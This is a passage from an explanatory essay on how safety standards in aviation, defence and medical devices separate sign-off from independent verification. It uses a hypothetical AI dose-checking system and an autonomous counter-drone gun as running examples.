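Even so, an assessment can be fairly brief. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, describes assessors who spot-check the main documents. One or two people prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site. An independent assessor's approval may therefore rest on a small sample.

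Lundteigen also writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI in these safety functions, partly because training data specifies a system's behavior only implicitly and engineers can't review a trained model as they would ordinary code. Under that reading, the hospital's dose check could in principle qualify, but the model that drafts the orders could not. Standards bodies are working on a new document that would cover AI.

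### Why the signer's rank doesn't count

These two standards show that it can matter who signs. They don't show that approval alone raises an assurance level, because the independent person also has to do some verification.

Suppose an independent engineer tests the dose check thoroughly and finds that it meets its requirements, but advises the hospital not to use it because the nurses haven't been trained. The test is still independent verification and still supports the claim about the dose check. The director's approval without such a test would not meet any objective that requires independence.

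Rank has no bearing on independence, so a junior programmer who had no part in writing the dose check can be independent of it when a chief engineer who wrote half of it is not. If the director had the skill and time, personally running the tests could count under DO-178C's separation of author and checker. At IEC 61508's higher safety integrity levels, the director might still be too close to the project, because responsibility for the work can compromise an assessor's independence even if the assessor wrote no code.

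The distinction between sign-off and verification has practical consequences, even if it arguably makes the strict rule true by definition, by counting every useful signature as verification rather than sign-off. In practice, a form may have one box for both, and an assessor's signature in that box may be the only record of the work. A reviewer who finds the signature can still ask which tests the assessor ran and what the results were. If the assessor ran no tests and read nothing, the signature should lose its credit, however independent the assessor was. The AI Assurance Levels likewise grade the checking that auditors do.

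### Do people check more carefully when they have to sign?

A defender of sign-offs can also argue that signatures improve the evidence indirectly. A director who must sign the dose check may insist on the 299 trials first. The trials would raise the assurance level, but the hospital would have run them because of the signature. Company accounts are one place to look for evidence of how often this happens.

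The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies to certify their financial statements. A month before it became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) used the order as a natural experiment. If investors learned something new from certification, share prices should have moved when executives signed or missed the deadline. The study found no significant reaction in either case.

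According to Florida State University (2007), Haslem's explanation was that the market had already worked out which companies had good accounts, so investors learned little from the sign-off.

*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same order. On average, shares in companies whose executives certified rose by more than market movements would predict. This matched the paper's prediction, based on the theory that a sworn statement makes the accounts more credible and narrows the gap between what managers and owners know.

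The disagreement matters for the value of a signature to an outsider, but neither result settles whether signing improves the evidence. Share prices reflect what investors believe, so they could rise because executives had ordered better checks, or because investors took a sworn statement as a sign that the existing accounts were sound.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) is more relevant, because it concerns the accounts themselves. Companies that chose to include a certification were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their earnings. However, companies with honest accounts may have been more willing to certify them. In that case the signature would indicate careful reporting but not cause it, and requiring every company to sign would make the signature a much weaker signal.

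*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. The paper described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment on 13,488 car insurance customers who reported their mileage. Governments tried putting the signature first on real forms.

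*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants in total and no benefit from signing first. Five of the seven researchers had also written the original paper. One study, with 1,235 participants, directly repeated the larger laboratory experiment from that paper. In the original experiment, signing first had reduced people's claims about how many puzzles they had solved by about one standard deviation, a very large effect. In the repeat, the difference was 0.04 of a standard deviation and not statistically significant.

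Kristal and colleagues also found a problem in the insurance data. Before anyone had signed the new forms, odometer readings averaged about 75,000 miles in the group that would sign at the bottom, compared with about 60,000 in the other group. Random assignment of so many customers should have produced nearly equal averages, so the assignment may have failed or never happened. The journal published its retraction notice for the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, according to a public note by Mazar, one of its authors.

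This failure is limited evidence about whether signing itself matters, because most of these experiments compared two places for a signature. Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about signing versus not signing, and the results they report on that question are mixed. Two experiments found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, while an unpublished one found less cheating among people who signed first than among people who signed nothing. Other laboratory work has found that a pledge of honesty beforehand can reduce cheating.

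A safety case needs evidence as well as honest reporting. If the hospital director honestly reports that nobody has run the test, the evidence is still missing. None of these studies measured whether signers collected more evidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how an approval process can continue after its checks have lost much of their independence. Two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in 2018 and 2019. All 346 people on board died, and the model was then grounded worldwide for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported. Investigators identified new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), as a contributor to both accidents.

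The FAA certifies American aircraft but delegates part of the work to manufacturers. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees did some of the certification work on Boeing's own aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The arrangement is attractive because Boeing's engineers had much better access to the design than a government office could. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

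In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, and it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model of aircraft, and gaps in communication compounded the problem. The inspector general also found that the delegation programme's process and structure did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough.

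The 61508 Association's guide distinguishes an audit, which checks whether people followed the safety procedures, from an assessment, which judges whether they achieved safety. The 737 MAX could have done well in an audit of the certification process, because the process took place. An assessor who asked whether the FAA understood the software it was certifying would have found a serious problem.

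A good check needs both independence and an understanding of the design, but these had also ended up in different organisations. The FAA was formally independent of Boeing but lacked a full understanding of MCAS. Boeing's delegated staff were closer to the design but worked for the company that wanted the approval. The findings don't prove that more independent staff would have prevented the crashes, since the FAA's poor understanding and weak guidance were separate failures.

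A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found similar pressure even after the crashes. It concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during the effort to get the aircraft flying again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, so they should have provided new evidence on one of the most important questions in the case.

The inspector general made 14 recommendations to the FAA on certification and on its oversight of Boeing, and the FAA agreed to all of them. Although Boeing employed the delegated staff, they could have counted as independent under the standard that IEC 61508 applies to internal assessors if they had separate management and resources. Without that separation, approvals under a delegation arrangement can show that the company's own engineers checked the work, and they should earn credit for that. Recording them as independent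 verification would give the aircraft a higher assurance level than anyone had established.

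## How does US defence acquisition handle risks that remain and tests that were not done?

American weapons programmes routinely field equipment that can hurt its users, so the Department of Defense has rules for who may accept a known risk and on what terms. The main ones are in MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard that defines acceptable risk as risk that an authority is willing to accept. Its software rules also cover unfinished safety work. If a test is not finished, the programme must record the risk and either pay for the test or get a sufficiently senior official to accept it.

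### How a programme rates a hazard

Engineers first ask how bad an accident could be. The Department of Defense uses four severity categories, and meeting any one criterion is enough to put a hazard in a category:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, harm that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
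- **Marginal:** an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

They then choose a probability level, from Frequent down to Improbable (generally less than one in a million). The two ratings together give the risk level.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
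|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training, warning or protective equipment can earn it.

Under the standard, failure data are generally preferable to verbal descriptions, but engineers without data may use descriptions such as "Unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". A Medium rating may therefore be based on years of records or on a brief discussion, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

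The programme then tries to reduce the risk, preferably by designing the hazard out. The next best options, in order, are changing the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, adding protective devices, and adding warnings. Procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. Engineers must also check that each measure works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.

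### Who may accept what remains

Someone has to accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes people to it, and under the department's acquisition instructions that person's rank depends on the risk level. A program manager, who runs a single programme, may accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks must be accepted by a Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks by the Component Acquisition Executive, the senior acquisition official of a military department or agency.

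The 2012 text left these assignments to DoD Instruction 5000.02. The current revision, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), refers more generally to the applicable instruction in the 5000 series.

Sending bigger risks to more senior people makes sense partly because a program manager has to report on cost and schedule, and so has a strong reason to keep the programme moving. A more senior official has other programmes to think about, but has probably seen less of the evidence.

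Serious and High risks also need the formal concurrence of a user representative. When a weapon goes into service, the representative is the command that officially represents its users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the danger. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the official who accepts the risk, which should make it easier for the representative to refuse.

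Requiring the user representative's concurrence is better than letting the buyers decide alone, because soldiers bear much of the danger and may know about conditions that the engineers have missed. It does less for civilians who live near the weapon. The concurrence is a second sign-off and does not test the system, so if the representative knows that dust blinds the sensors at a particular base, that information should still be recorded in the file.

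The standard ties risk to a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or entry into service. Accepting the risk of a trial on an empty range therefore doesn't cover use beside a town. The government must keep a record of the configuration and the supporting documents for the life of the system. If accident reports or field experience later change the risk assessment, someone must accept the revised risk.

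This matters a great deal for AI because a retrained model is a new configuration, even if nothing else about the weapon has changed. The matrix rates hazards one at a time, so it doesn't give the total risk for a system with dozens of accepted risks.

### Why software has its own rules

Engineers can count how often a type of valve sticks, but software is usually specific to one application. The standard warns that engineers can't estimate a single software function's probability of failure from historical data. The standard therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over dangerous equipment. It combines this with severity to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most work.

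| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or shows information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
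| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

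The index sets the "level of rigor", the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for sufficient confidence that the software will work as required. The level of rigor is an assurance level under another name. Two programs that do the same job get the same index even if one is well written and the other careless, so the index isn't a risk rating.

| Index | Required work | Recorded risk if the work is unfinished | Who may accept that risk |
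|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High | Component Acquisition Executive, with user concurrence |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious | Program Executive Officer, with user concurrence |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium | Program manager |
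| 4 | Safety testing | Low | Program manager |
| 5 | None | Not applicable | Nobody needs to |

If any required work is missing or incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to the system's risk at the level in the third column. The program manager must then document a choice between funding the work and preparing a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk, and neither choice lets anyone mark the missing work as done.

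### An autonomous gun without its tests

For example, a gun that defends an air base against drones might use AI software that identifies a target and fires too quickly for anyone to intervene. If it mistakes a helicopter for a drone, people will die, so the severity is Catastrophic. The software is in control category 1, its index is 1, and it needs all four kinds of analysis as well as in-depth testing.

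Suppose the engineers complete the analysis, but the gun is due at the base before they can test whether it can distinguish helicopters from drones. The programme has to record a High risk. The program manager can't accept a risk at that level, so must either pay for the tests or take the case to the Component Acquisition Executive. If the executive accepts the risk and the user representative concurs, the gun can go to the base.

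The missing tests have raised both the recorded risk and the rank of the person who must sign. But the tests are still missing after the executive signs, and nobody knows any more about how the gun responds to helicopters, so the assurance level is the same as when the engineers stopped work.

The same is true if they finish the tests and skip only the code analysis. They have done the work that index 2 requires on software that needs index 1, and the executive's acceptance doesn't replace the missing analysis.

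Code analysis could be a persistent problem for AI because engineers can't review a trained model as they would ordinary code. The Department of Defense expects programmes to assess the hazards of AI and autonomy within the system safety process, but the main joint guide to the software tasks, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), is older than today's frontier models. Unless the department settles on an equivalent to code analysis, every AI function at index 1 could carry a High risk for as long as it is in service. Executives might then sign for High risks so often that the rating no longer helped them identify the worst cases.

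### Where the software rules fall short

The rule for unfinished work is probably the most useful part of the standard for AI developers, because it stops them from treating missing evidence as a sign of low risk, at least when the software is powerful and the possible harm is severe. The rule has several weaknesses, though.

The rating is crude. An index 1 programme gets the same High rating whether it skips one task or all of them, so after the first omission the rating gives no reason to finish the rest. High can also mean either that tests showed the gun firing at helicopters or that nobody ran the tests. The formal assessment can include the reason, but an official who sees only a list of ratings can't tell which it was.

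The recorded risk level isn't always a worst case either. Software in control category 4 that could contribute to a death has an index of 3, so unfinished work on it counts as a Medium risk. In the ordinary matrix, Medium is also the rating for a catastrophic accident with a probability below one in a million. The lower rating reflects the software's limited control, but it assumes that the people using the software would notice its mistakes.

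That assumption matters a lot for AI. Suppose a model recommends targets and an officer decides whether to fire. If the officer must act on the display immediately, the software belongs in category 2 and a gap goes to the Component Acquisition Executive. If several independent safeguards cover each hazard, it belongs in category 3 and the gap goes to the Program Executive Officer. If someone successfully argues that the model only influences the officer, the program manager can accept the gap without the user representative's concurrence.

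An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may approve the next one without much thought. The programme should therefore get credit for human control only after someone has shown that the officer catches the model's errors. The definition of category 3 supports this, because it requires several independent safeguards, which one tired officer does not provide.

A programme may also use a tailored matrix if the responsible part of the department formally approves it. There can be good reasons for this, and AI may well need different tasks. But if the tailored matrix required less testing, the gun would meet its requirement because the approval had lowered it. The gap would then disappear from the record without anyone having produced new evidence.

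All the standard index levels for safety software require safety testing, so the hospital's dose check would have a gap under any of them. If the drafted orders went straight to an automatic dispenser and an overdose could kill, the index would be 1 and the 299 missing trials would count as a High risk. The director might then have to ask someone more senior to sign.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

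Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials under a separate Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09). The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

According to War on the Rocks, officials conduct the review twice, first after experiments and prototypes but before formal development, and again before the weapon enters service. They could catch a bad idea at the first review, before the department has spent years on it, and can consider the finished weapon's test results at the second.

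Several kinds of system are exempt, including non-lethal ones and autonomous defences for bases and ships, on the grounds that existing processes already make them safe enough. The imaginary gun might well be exempt too, in which case protecting helicopters from it would depend more on MIL-STD-882E.

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, explained in a Breaking Defense article (2023) that a working group gathers the information into a package and senior officials make the decision. Their approval can therefore be only as well informed as the package and their questions about it.

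The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole that the 2023 revision had kept. The criticism has some force, because urgency makes a weapon more useful but not safer. However, waiving the review does not necessarily waive the tests, so a weapon could skip the review and still be thoroughly tested. Its test evidence would then lack an outside check, so nobody should later describe the weapon as having passed the review.

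It is hard to say how strict the reviewers are. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger it, or officials had granted waivers. Either way, the policy had produced no record of approvals and refusals in seven years, so any likelihood ratio for the reviewers' approval would have been a guess.

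The rules may also have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update could change the list of exempt weapons and the conditions for a waiver. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a public argument about military AI that centred on the directive.

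### Recording the risk of delay

The latest policies put more pressure on the people who can refuse approval. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo requires reviewers to treat any delay in handling requests for these weapons as an operational risk.

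A corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone memo, dated 5 November, requires senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). They report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to lead its counter-drone work.

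Most of the reported changes concern approvals rather than tests. The department is to create a single process that cuts the time to get an authority to operate (permission to run a system on its networks) from months to days or weeks. This process is for systems that have already passed testing and validation. Weapon safety reviews continue, and the task force will keep a shared library of hazard assessments and approved safeguards for them.

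Sharing assessments could save time without losing evidence. If one base has shown that a jammer doesn't disrupt aircraft radios, a second base shouldn't have to start again. But the second base may have different aircraft or a newer version of the jammer's software, so someone still needs to check that the old assessment applies there.

The presidential memorandum also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment while requiring rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems. It orders standard methods for this work within 120 days and asks for plans for an AI test range. If those arrive on time, programmes may have less reason to ask for exceptions.

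The memorandum's most detailed rules for exceptions concern suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but may grant waivers where national security requires the relationship. A waiver can last no more than a year and is subject to appropriate safeguards and closer oversight. The head of the agency must personally report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. These conditions are sensible, and would apply at least as well to waivers for missing safety tests.

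The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that another 2026 order requires the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI. A developer that thinks its model is too unreliable for a particular weapon would find it harder to keep the model out by contract. Its doubts could still be useful evidence, and a programme would be unwise to leave them out of the file even if the developer cannot block the use.

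### When speed is worth the risk

Hegseth's case for speed is understandable, because unauthorised drones have flown over American bases and other sensitive sites, sometimes reportedly in coordinated swarms. If a reviewer spends three months on a request, the base remains exposed during that time, and older approval systems often made that exposure hard to see.

Suppose a base expects ten drone attacks while engineers finish testing the gun, and each attack has an even chance of killing one person. Without the gun, the base should expect five deaths. If the gun stops four attacks in five, that falls to one. But there is also a probability p that the software has a fault that will lead it to shoot down a helicopter with twenty people on board during those months. The expected number of deaths with the gun is then

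1 + 20p

This is lower than five as long as p is below 20%. If the engineers have good reason to think p is nearer 2%, the base should probably use the gun now and finish the tests while it is in service. If they have no idea what p is, the urgency of the attacks doesn't help them estimate it. The argument for speed still needs some evidence about the gun, though less than a full test programme would supply.

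The base also usually has options between using the untested gun without restrictions and having no gun. It could keep helicopters out of the gun's range, or require a soldier to approve each shot. Either condition might preserve much of the gun's benefit while the engineers run the tests.

MIL-STD-882E already requires programmes to record the danger of going ahead with unfinished work. If they also recorded an honest estimate of the harm from waiting, an official could compare the two. But a denial isn't automatically a harmful delay. If the reviewer refused because the gun had fired at a helicopter in a trial, the refusal may have prevented more deaths than it caused.

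A tester could fairly object that the new rule discourages reviewers from refusing weapons. Their refusals go to a task force whose spokesperson told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Suppose reviewers used to approve 90% of safe weapons and 20% of unsafe ones, and the pressure raises those figures to 99% and 50%. If 900 of every 1,000 proposed weapons are safe, units get 81 more safe weapons and 30 more unsafe ones. That could be a good trade in a war but a terrible one in peacetime. In either case, the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 4.5 to about 2, so an approval gives a soldier weaker evidence that a weapon is safe.

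The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safety and legal protections in the defence bill for the 2027 financial year. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, separately assess the presidential memorandum. They disagree less about its principles than about whether the government will follow them. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. He adds that any standard depends on the means to verify it, and wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz supports the memorandum's emphasis on holding commanders accountable for how they use AI, but doubts that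 the administration will respect the checks that make such accountability work.

Commanders can be accountable for a decision without knowing whether the gun recognises helicopters. If it shoots one down, their signatures will help investigators establish who accepted the risk, but a test that found the fault beforehand would have helped the helicopter's crew more.

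## When may a medical device be used before the usual evidence exists?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let doctors use a medical device on weaker evidence than usual if the disease is very rare or the government has declared an emergency. In both cases, the label must disclose that the evidence is weaker. Medical device companies also sell products that they know will harm some patients, because operations, scans and drug treatment carry risks that no designer can remove. International standards set out how these companies decide which risks are acceptable and what they do with a product that fails an inspection.

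### Setting the limit first

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including medical software, so the supplier of the hospital's drug-order system could use it. The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels.

In American weapons programmes, a risk is acceptable if the right official is willing to accept it. A device manufacturer has to decide earlier which risks are acceptable. Van Vroonhoven (2022) explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that top management first writes a policy that takes account of regulations, technical standards and the known concerns of the people affected. The company then turns the policy into criteria for the particular device and puts them in its risk management plan, so that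 it can judge the remaining risks objectively later.

Suppose the supplier decides that its system may cause serious harm in at most 1 of every 100,000 orders. Engineers can estimate the probability of harm, P, by multiplying two other probabilities:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability of a hazardous situation, here an over-limit dose that gets past the dose check. P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. If the model drafts an over-limit dose in 1 order in 100, and the check misses 1 in 100 of those, P1 is 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 20 of the missed doses seriously harms a patient, P, the product of P1 and P2, is 1 in 200,000, which is within the limit. But if the check misses 1 over-limit dose in 10, P rises to 1 in 20,000, five times the limit. Without the 299 trials, the supplier has little idea which miss rate is closer to the truth.

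If the supplier had waited for the worse figure before choosing a limit, somebody would probably have suggested that 1 in 20,000 was fine. A company can still choose a lenient limit at the start, but it has to do so before it knows which product will need that limit to pass. Local regulations may also require the company to reduce risks as far as possible.

The standard leaves plenty of room for judgement. Its introduction describes a framework for applying "experience, insight and judgment" systematically. For example, people have to judge where the limit should be and how likely harm is when there are few data. But they make those judgements openly, so a reviewer can dispute the 1 in 20 figure without disputing anyone's authority.

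### When the risk is still too high

A manufacturer that finds an unacceptable risk has to try to reduce it, starting with a safer design and leaving warnings and instructions for last, which is much the same order a weapons programme follows. It then has to verify that each measure is in place and works.

When a device's risk stays above the limit and nobody can find a practicable way to lower it further, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis, which uses data and published research to determine whether the device's benefits outweigh its risk. If they don't, the manufacturer can change the device or restrict its use, perhaps by excluding vulnerable patients. If the benefits still don't outweigh the risk, van Vroonhoven writes, the manufacturer has to abandon the device.

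For example, the 299 trials might show that the dose check misses 1 order in 10, because the pharmacy's records are too inconsistent for any software to do better. The supplier could compare the system with what doctors do now. If handwritten orders lead to three times as many overdoses, patients may be better off with the system even though its risk exceeds the limit. The supplier might still exclude children, for whom a small dosing error can be much more serious.

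This is an approval of a risk above the normal limit, so it closely resembles the director's signature. But the supplier would first need to know roughly how often the check fails and have evidence that the benefits outweigh the risk. A supplier that has skipped the trials can't use this approval to avoid them, because it hasn't verified that its own safeguard works.

A company might overestimate the benefits of its own product when weighing them against the risks. ISO acknowledges that people value risks and benefits differently, and its standard does not cover the decision to use a device on a particular patient. The patient, or a doctor who knows the patient, has to make that decision, so the manufacturer must tell doctors about any significant risks that remain.

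Van Vroonhoven distinguishes this disclosure from a warning. A warning such as "Do not use this system for children" is an instruction that reduces the risk if people follow it. A disclosure such as "The check misses about 1 over-limit order in 10" doesn't reduce the risk by itself, but it lets a doctor decide whether to rely on the system.

### Adding up the risks that remain

A device can pass every one of these judgements and still be too dangerous. Suppose the drug-order system has 20 separate hazards, each with a 1% chance of seriously harming someone in a given year. The supplier might reasonably accept each of them. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes serious harm during the year is

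1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Manufacturers must therefore judge the overall residual risk separately, after they have dealt with the individual risks. Van Vroonhoven gives two reasons why risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. Several small risks can add up to a large one, and a company may have relied on one safeguard to control two independent risks. If the hospital's dose check and the warning on the nurse's screen use the same table of maximum doses, for instance, one error in the table defeats both.

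The previous edition of the standard handled this judgement in two steps. The manufacturer compared the overall risk with its criteria, then considered the benefits if the risk was too high. It was unclear which criteria applied and which individual risks belonged in the total. Since 2019, the manufacturer has made a single evaluation, weighing all the remaining risks against the device's benefits. It has to write the method and criteria into the plan in advance, and the criteria can differ from those for single risks.

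The method may include data on similar devices and the judgement of experts from several fields. Expert judgement seems unavoidable, since there is no obvious way to add a 1% chance of a burn to a 2% chance of a delayed diagnosis. But the experts need evidence to combine. If nobody has tested half of the safeguards, the overall judgement will have the same gaps, and a panel of experts can easily make them harder to see.

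Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer checks that it has carried out the plan and that the overall risk is acceptable. People with the appropriate authority sign the resulting report. A reader who wants to know whether the dose check works can follow the file back to the test.

The judgement can also stop being valid after the launch, so the manufacturer has to keep collecting information and must act if the benefits no longer outweigh the risks. This may happen even if the device hasn't changed, because doctors may find it less useful than the company expected or a rival may bring out something safer.

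### Using a part that failed inspection

ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical device companies, covers products that don't match their specification. Under clause 8.3.2, a company that finds the problem before delivery can correct it, keep the product from its intended use, or accept the product "under concession". A concession needs a justification as well as an approval, and the company must still meet any regulations that apply.

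These rules became more important in the United States on 2 February 2026, when FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* took effect and made the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 part of the requirements for manufacturers.

Suppose the supplier also makes a cabinet that dispenses the drugs, and a batch of 500 cabinet doors arrives 0.2 millimetres too thick. The engineers measure the hinges, close the doors a few thousand times and find that the finished cabinets still meet every requirement. A manager reads their report and signs a concession. The doors are still recorded as too thick, but the company has evidence that the thickness doesn't matter.

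The FDA publishes a manual for auditors who inspect manufacturers on behalf of regulators in the United States, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan. Under the manual, auditors who find a concession look for the justification and the signature. They must also confirm that the company considered the risk and determined that the finished device meets its specified requirements, and watch for concessions that have led to devices outside their specifications.

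The signature is necessary but not enough. If an auditor found 500 signed concessions with no reasons attached, each one would be a problem. The manual's condition makes the most sense for parts and materials, because a finished device can't both fail its own specification and meet it.

A concession would not help much with the hospital's missing test. The manager who accepts the doors knows what is wrong with them and why it is harmless, but nobody knows whether anything is wrong with the dose check. So nobody can determine that the system meets its requirements, and the auditors mainly look for that determination.

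The auditors' manual lists concession records, complaints and service records among the useful sources of information about quality problems. If the supplier accepts thick doors every month, the records should lead someone to ask what is wrong at the factory.

### Devices for very rare diseases

The rules so far concern what a manufacturer may decide for itself. A manufacturer that needs the FDA's premarket approval for a device normally has to provide a reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, but two exceptions let the agency accept less.

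| | Humanitarian device exemption | Emergency use authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| When it is available | The disease affects no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States, and no comparable device is on the market | The government has declared an emergency, and no approved alternative is adequate and available |
| Evidence of benefit | Probable benefit | Reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" |
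| Judgement of risk | No unreasonable or significant risk, and the probable benefit outweighs the risk | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks |
| Label | Effectiveness not demonstrated | Authorised for emergency use, not approved |
| How it can end | The FDA may withdraw it once a comparable device has met the ordinary standard | It ends when the government ends the emergency declaration |

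Congress created the humanitarian exemption in 1990 because some diseases have too few patients for a normal trial. Suppose the current treatment for a disease helps 50% of patients and a new device would help 60%. A trial would need roughly 770 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical threshold. If 100 Americans developed the disease each year and all of them joined the trial, enrolment alone would take nearly eight years.

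Insisting strictly on the ordinary standard could leave these patients with nothing, but a manufacturer seeking the exemption must still look for evidence. According to FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market*, an applicant must submit all the relevant clinical experience it can reasonably obtain, whether favourable or not, along with laboratory data and details of how it will make the device. The FDA can still refuse and ask for new clinical evidence. It has 75 days to decide, compared with 180 for an ordinary approval that doesn't go to an advisory panel.

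Several restrictions make the route unattractive to a company that could have run a proper trial. The limit on patient numbers rules out most diseases, and it was stricter before the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, when the disease had to affect fewer than 4,000 people a year. Companies also usually can't profit from these devices. The exceptions are mainly devices for children, and even then companies can profit only up to a yearly quota. FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption* gives the example of a treatment that needs two devices per patient, for which the quota would be 2 × 8,000, or 16,000 devices. After that, the company can keep selling but can't profit from further sales until the next year.

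Even after the FDA has approved the device for sale, an ethics committee or another suitable committee at the hospital generally also has to approve its use there. This lets the hospital consider whether its own surgeons have the right skills. The committee's approval adds no evidence that the device works, so it is a second sign-off much like the user's concurrence in a weapons programme.

The label must carry a disclaimer that ends: "The effectiveness of this device for this use has not been demonstrated." This matters because the decision is still officially an FDA approval, and a surgeon who heard only that could easily assume the device had passed the ordinary test. Unlike the director's signature on the hospital's file, the disclaimer makes clear that permission to use the device is not evidence that it works.

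Many ordinary devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called a predicate. Under FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE) Program* (2019), a device with a humanitarian exemption can't serve as a predicate. Otherwise, companies could bring a series of devices to market, each justified by its equivalence to the one before, without anyone having shown that any of them works.

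A manufacturer that later collects enough evidence can apply for ordinary approval. If that device or a competitor's comparable one is approved, the FDA may withdraw the exemption after giving notice and offering a hearing, since there is no longer a reason to accept less evidence. Many exempt devices may never gather enough evidence, because the diseases they treat will remain rare.

### Permission during an emergency

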